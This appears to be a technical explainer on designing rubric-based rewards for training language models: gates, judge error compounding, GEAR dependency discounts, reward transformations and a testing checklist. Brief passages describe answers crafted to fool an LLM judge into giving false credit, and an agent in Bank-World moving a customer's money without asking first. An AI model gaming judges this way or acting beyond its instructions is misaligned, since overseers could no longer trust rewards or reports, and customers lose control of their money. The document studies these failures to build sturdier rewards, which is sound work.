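*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gives a clearer reason to use them. It tests AI agents on 50 tasks at simulated banks and sets the reward to zero if an agent fails any mandatory requirement. In one task, an agent correctly calculated that $10,105.91 remained after a truck sale, then put all of it into the customer's operating account without finding out how much the customer wanted there. A sum would have given the agent credit for the arithmetic. Under Bank-World's rules, it would have failed even if it had guessed the right amount, because it needed the customer's instruction first.

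Rupawalla also checked what reward an agent could get by doing nothing. In 45 of the 50 tasks, a gate reduces the reward to zero. In the other five, inaction triggers no gate, and the maximum reward ranges from 0.67 to 0.90, assuming the judge passes everything left for it to decide.

Bank-World is a test, not a training method, but its results show what training a policy on such a reward would be like. Of 1,600 attempts by four leading models, 812 scored zero, 658 got full marks and only 130 fell in between. All 32 attempts at one task scored zero, so a policy trained with GRPO would have learned nothing from that task.

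### How judging errors compound

Suppose a judge is right about each criterion 92% of the time and its errors are independent. It would be right about all five criteria in a rubric only 66% of the time (0.92⁵), so a reward that requires all five would reject about a third of perfect answers.

The next table compares that reward with the plain average of the same five verdicts.

| Criteria the answer really meets | Average reward under the sum | Chance of passing a gate on all five |
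|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.04% |

The gate separates a perfect answer from one with a single fault at least as well as the sum does. Its noise is larger, but so is the gap between the two rewards, which is 1.1 standard deviations of the noise under the gate and 1.0 under the sum. However, the gate hardly ever distinguishes an answer that meets three criteria from one that meets two, so it gives a weak policy almost no guidance.

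Real errors compound less than this calculation suggests, because they tend to occur in the same answers. The trained judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* judged 95.0% of criteria correctly. With about 3.15 criteria per question, it would have judged every criterion correctly for 85% of answers if its errors were independent, and it did so for 87.3%. Before training, the same model judged 71.7% of criteria correctly. Independent errors would have left 35% of answers with every criterion judged correctly, but the measured figure was 51.9%.

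In Bank-World, errors hardly compounded. Two judges agreed on 97.0% of the single-turn criteria that models assessed and 96.4% of the multi-turn ones. In about 98% of attempts, they also agreed on whether the agent had completed the whole task. But programs make many of the decisive checks, and both judges relied on the same programs. An attempt with several faults also fails even if a judge misses one.

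### Credit that depends on other criteria

A gate cancels the whole reward, which is too much when a failure undermines only part of the answer. GEAR, a method from Lv and colleagues, instead reduces the score of each criterion that depends on a failed one. It is meant to prevent what they call false credit propagation, in which a criterion adds credit or a penalty even though the condition that makes it relevant is missing.

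GEAR uses three kinds of links between criteria. With a weak prerequisite, the dependent criterion keeps 60% of its score when the other criterion fails. With a strong prerequisite, it keeps 20%. With an activation link, it keeps nothing, because the criterion applies only if the other one holds. The adjusted score is

qᵢ = pᵢ · Πⱼ (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) λⱼᵢ)

where pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, j runs over the criteria it depends on, and λⱼᵢ is the retention value: 0.6, 0.2 or 0. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights.

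The example below concerns a patient with leg cramps whose potassium level is normal. The criteria are adapted from Lv and colleagues' instructions, but the weights, scores and second link are made up.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Depends on | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Says that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal | 5 | 0.1 | Nothing | 0.10 |
| B. Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause | 3 | 0.9 | A, strongly | 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25 |
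| C. Suggests warm compresses | 2 | 0.9 | B, weakly | 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6) = 0.63 |

The plain sum gives (0.5 + 2.7 + 1.8)/10 = 0.50. GEAR gives (0.5 + 0.76 + 1.26)/10 = 0.25. The suggestion about compresses loses some credit, even though the judge was confident about it, because the conclusion it is based on has lost its support. If B activated C instead, C's score would fall to 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.23.

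A person can follow every step of this calculation, but can't read C's contribution without also reading B's and A's. HealthBench rubrics average about 11 links each, so explaining one reward may mean tracing several chains.

Lv and colleagues trained two policies with the same rubrics, judge and training algorithm, changing only the reward. The scores are averages over tests in medicine, writing and law, and the flat, hard-gate and GEAR results are each the mean of three runs.

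| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same links | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Flat sum, conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The flat sum with rewritten criteria achieved more than half of GEAR's gain. A builder can therefore keep a plain sum and still get much of the benefit by writing each condition into the criterion that depends on it, for example by changing "suggests warm compresses" to "correctly rules out low potassium and suggests warm compresses".

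The final scores are ordinary rubric scores, so they don't show whether the answers improved in ways that the rubrics omit. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers to the flat sum's in 72.9% of the pairs where they had a preference, but they were judging how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the medical or legal content was correct.

### When the links are wrong

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, draws GEAR's links before training. It labels each criterion as a core requirement, an extra, a penalty or a condition, then identifies which pairs depend on each other. A program removes any loops. The model is given the prompt and the rubric but not the answers, so the links are the same for every answer to a prompt.

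The gain depends on having sensible links. When Lv and colleagues rewired the links at random, the Qwen2.5-7B policy scored 65.6, slightly below the flat sum. With the right links but the same retention value for every link, it scored 70.0. Missing links also do harm because they leave false credit in place.

One example in the instructions shows that a plausible link between criteria can do harm. In it, "mentions the patient is pregnant" activates a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. Suppose an answer recommends the drug and never mentions the pregnancy. If the judge scores the penalty at 0.95 and the mention at 0.05, the adjusted penalty is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The answer escapes nearly the whole penalty because it overlooks the fact that makes the drug dangerous. Whether the patient is pregnant depends on the prompt, not on the answer, so the penalty should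 be active for every answer to that prompt.

In GEAR, a failed criterion can only reduce the credit for another, so the method doesn't cover two instructions that can substitute for each other, or extra content that obscures the main point.

### Making the weakest score count most

A builder can also keep the sum and change the scores that go into it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed this for policies that have to be both helpful and harmless. They started with a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each quality and called an answer good on a quality if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The combined reward is

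u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ^ref(x))

where rᵢ is the score on quality i, rᵢ^ref is the reference answer's score, and σ turns the difference into a probability. If the judgments of the different qualities are independent for a given answer, u is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good on all of them, because logarithms turn products into sums.

| | Chance of beating the helpfulness reference | Chance of beating the harmlessness reference | Sum of raw score differences | Transformed sum |
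|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | −0.21 |
| Answer 2 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | −0.81 |

The raw sum gives the two answers equal scores because answer 2's harmlessness makes up for its poor helpfulness. The transformed sum gives answer 1 a higher score. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training on the transformed sum would multiply the ratio of answer 1's probability to answer 2's by about 1.8.

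The transformation makes improvements count for less as a score rises. One more point of raw score adds about 1 − p to the reward, where p is the chance of beating the reference. For answer 2, this increase is 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. No quality can contribute more than 0, so an excellent score on one can't make up for a very bad score on another.

Wang and colleagues trained policies on the raw sum and on the transformed sum, using KL penalties of different strengths. Policies trained on the transformed sum did better at every distance from the starting model. Those trained on the raw sum usually became worse at one of the two qualities, and got worse overall when they moved far from the starting model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data graded the policies, so errors in those data could have affected both training and grading.

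Each contribution is still readable, but only together with its reference. The harmlessness reference was a stock refusal, and the helpfulness reference was a score that only about 15% of the starting model's answers would exceed. Lowering a reference makes that quality count for less, without changing anything labelled as a weight.

This method suits a few graded qualities that every answer needs. It does little for an ordinary rubric. A yes-or-no criterion has only two possible scores, so transforming them only changes the criterion's weight. In a list of thirty graded criteria, the transformation would treat every optional extra as a requirement.

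Yazdani and colleagues later proposed using item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams, to estimate an answer's quality from its whole pattern of verdicts. In one version, the estimate always ranks answers by a weighted sum, and each criterion's weight reflects how well it separates good answers from bad ones. In another, the weights change with the answer's quality, so two answers with the same total can get different rewards. In that version, a criterion has no fixed point value.

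### Leaving the combination to a judge

A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one rating can apply conditions that nobody wrote as a formula, such as detecting that a correct referral is buried or that two instructions repeat each other. As the last section described, this method did as well as grouped criteria on medical prompts. It was also unusually consistent. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the spread in appropriateness over three runs was 0.1 points, compared with 2.2 for the sum.

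The judge may explain its rating, but the rating doesn't necessarily follow from the explanation. To find out how much one criterion counted, an auditor has to edit the answer and get a new rating, as with any black-box reward model.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that a single overall verdict contains little information about any one criterion. Suppose a judge compares two stories, and originality has a tenth of the influence on its choice. The verdict then reflects only a tenth of any difference in originality, mixed with differences in coherence, style and everything else. If the stories are otherwise closely matched, one overall verdict contains about a hundredth as much information about originality as a verdict on originality alone. A policy trained on overall verdicts would therefore be slow to improve one particular quality.

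Long or technical rubrics can also be hard to apply in one reading, which may be why the single overall rating helped less in science than the rewritten groups did.

### Why strict rules help in some studies and hurt in others

Hard gates did worse than a flat sum in Lv and colleagues' experiments, while requiring groups of criteria to be met together did better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. *AdvancedIF* (2025) tested an even stricter rule, which rewards an answer only if it meets every criterion, against a reward for the share of criteria met. It used each reward to train Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, to follow detailed instructions. The model scored 51.4 before this training, 53.6 after training on the share of criteria met, and 58.1 after training on the stricter rule.

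Part of the difference comes from how the tests are scored. AdvancedIF gives credit only to answers that meet every criterion, as the strict reward does. Lv and colleagues' tests give partial credit, so canceling partial credit during training works against the final score. Even in AdvancedIF, the strict reward did worse than the share-based reward (56.4 versus 64.4) on conversations where the model had to remember earlier instructions.

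Lv and colleagues' hard gates round the judge's probability for each prerequisite to a yes or no, so one wrong "no" cancels valid credit elsewhere. When the researchers lowered GEAR's retention values to about 0.13, 0.002 and 0, the policy still scored 68.0, four points more than with hard gates. This suggests that most of the harm probably came from rounding the probabilities rather than from strong discounts. Fan and colleagues point out that judges' probabilities often end up close to 0 or 1, so GEAR's advantage may shrink with an overconfident judge.

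The grouped rewards avoid much of the compounding because each group gets a single verdict, and a mistaken verdict affects only that group's share of the reward.

The last difference is how often the policy passes. If each answer passes an all-or-nothing rule with probability p, all eight answers in a group get the same reward with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. When p is 50%, which is close to the untrained model's average in AdvancedIF, this probability is under 1%, but it rises to 66% when p is 5%. Strict rules are therefore most likely to help when partial success has little value, the judge is accurate, and the policy already succeeds fairly often. In other cases, discounts or partial credit are safer.

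### Choosing a rule

A builder should begin with the interactions that people confirm in the four-version test described earlier, and leave everything else as a sum.

| Interaction | How to encode it | What a reader then has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | A gate, checked by a program where possible | Whether the gate failed, before reading any points |
| Prerequisite | A condition in the criterion's wording, or a discount as in GEAR | The judge's reading of the condition, or the other criterion's score |
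| Conditional relevance | A condition in the wording, or no criterion at all on prompts where it can't apply | Whether the condition depends on the prompt or the answer |
| Redundancy | One criterion that either item satisfies | Which item the answer contained |
| Excess | One verdict on whether the main point stays clear | The judge's explanation, which may not match its verdict |

The judge's error rate limits how many gates a reward can have. To reject no more than 10% of good answers, a reward with one gate can use a judge that wrongly fails 10% of them, but a reward with five gates needs an error rate of about 2% per gate, if the errors are independent. *RAR^2* (2026) separates stable differences between answers from noise in repeated judgments of the same answer. A criterion whose scores mostly reflect noise shouldn't be a gate.

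Repeated judging won't reveal an error that the judge makes every time, so the builder also needs to test the judge with answers written to fool it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, one such answer was to a question about which part of a power plant makes steam. It described the "main heat exchange vessel" without naming the boiler, and a judge gave it full credit. A program that compared the name extracted from the answer with the correct one gave it no credit. Using programs where possible lowered the rate of false credit on answers designed to earn it from 21.2% to 18.0%, but hardly changed accuracy on ordinary answers.

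Before training, the builder can test each candidate rule on a few hundred prompts:

1. Score a correct answer, an equally correct one that takes another approach, and an empty or evasive one. The first two should earn full marks and the third almost nothing.
2. Damage the correct answer in one place at a time. Remove a key fact but keep the conclusions that depend on it, for example, or add irrelevant advice. Rupawalla made 141 such changes to agents' actions, including payments that were wrong by one cent, and the automatic checks caught 120 of them.
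3. Have the policy write eight answers to each prompt, and count how often all eight get the same reward. If most groups tie, use partial credit or fewer gates.
4. Find the pairs of answers that the new rule and the plain sum rank differently, and ask people which answer is better without showing them the rewards. If they don't side with the new rule, keep the sum.
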